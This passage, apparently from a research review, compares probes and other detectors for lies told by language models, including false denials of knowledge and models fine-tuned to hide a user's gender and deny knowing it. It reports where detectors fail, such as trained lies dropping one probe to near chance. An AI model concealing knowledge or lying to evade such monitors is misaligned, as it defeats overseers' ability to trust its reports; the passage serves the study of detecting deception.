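The wording of the replies can explain most of this result. Al Zami and colleagues report that 125 of the model's 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A detector that simply flags denials would therefore have:

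AUROC = (1 + 125/139 − 135/2,000) / 2 ≈ 0.92

A detector that treats denials as a sign of honesty would have an AUROC of 0.08, close to the probe's 0.12.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found similar failures on Mistral Small 24B, where five kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19. They conclude that the model represents false denials and direct fabrications in opposite ways. But they trained the probes on fabricated claims, so the probes may simply classify a reply as honest when it makes no claim.

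Al Zami and colleagues removed the difference in wording by comparing false and honest denials that used the same sentence. They also built a "knowledge direction" without using any lies the model had written. They paired 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer with the same denials, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The table compares this direction with random directions, and its last column gives the value that 97.5% of the random directions scored below.

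| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

(The Gemma replies shared only their opening sentence, and just 34 of them were lies.)

The results on Llama and Mistral suggest that false denials can be distinguished from honest ones by their activations, even when they can't be distinguished by their text. But the two groups of denials were responses to different questions, which is probably why even random directions could score above 0.7. The knowledge direction may therefore detect how familiar a question is, as in the experiments on known and unknown names, rather than anything specific to lying.

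### Larger models and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They prompted each model to lie about trivia it could answer correctly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. Detection tended to be better in more capable models, which is some evidence that the signal doesn't disappear with scale.

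Lies that came from training were harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide a behaviour or belief. One version learned that its user was female. It used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning showed that it was hiding this information.

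On these models, the median balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The accuracy of a second probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to produce the same lie about gender, the second probe still reached 0.85, so training probably caused its decline. The first probe failed whether the lie was prompted or trained. These results partly support the prediction that practised lies look more ordinary, although both probes are supervised and neither measures typicality.

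Another language model, which read both the written reasoning and the answer, reached 0.82. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues had used the written reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

Other work finds more similarity between kinds of deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. For invented claims, the directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, and one trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies perfectly detected lies in Russian,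 Chinese, Spanish and German. Such probes might still respond to the role the model is playing, since the role can stay the same when the language changes.

### Could one detector serve for both?

A detector of missing knowledge can't identify both hallucination and deception on its own, because the meaning of its reading depends on what the model writes.

| | Model has the answer | Model lacks the answer |
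|---|---|---|
| It states an answer | Correct answer, lie or error despite knowledge | Usually a hallucination |
| It says it doesn't know | False denial | Honest refusal |

A detector that flags every sign of missing knowledge catches many hallucinations, but it also flags honest refusals and misses the false denials. Reversing its score catches the false denials but flags correct answers. Al Zami and colleagues' knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.239 on a dataset from a model trained to invent citations, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

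A probe for known falsehoods is more promising. It looks for a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it writes, so it could catch lies and perhaps some errors the model makes despite knowing the right answer. But it should miss the invented doctorate, because if the model never learned where Martin Monperrus studied, the invention doesn't contradict anything the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues also would not expect such a detector to catch a model that is simply mistaken.

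An outlier score could in principle flag both guesses and lies, since it doesn't depend on what caused them. But because of this generality, the scores in the experiments on quirky models flagged true answers as readily as false ones when the model behaved differently from the reference set. Someone would still have to find out whether a flagged answer was a guess, a lie or a correct answer in an unusual setting.

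Two separate scores seem more practical, one for whether the model has an answer and one for whether its reply conflicts with that answer. A fair test would use the same questions for models that have learned the answers and models that haven't, and would prompt each model both to answer and to say it doesn't know. Neither Al Zami and colleagues nor Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on ordinary hallucinations, so their results don't show how well combining the two scores would work.
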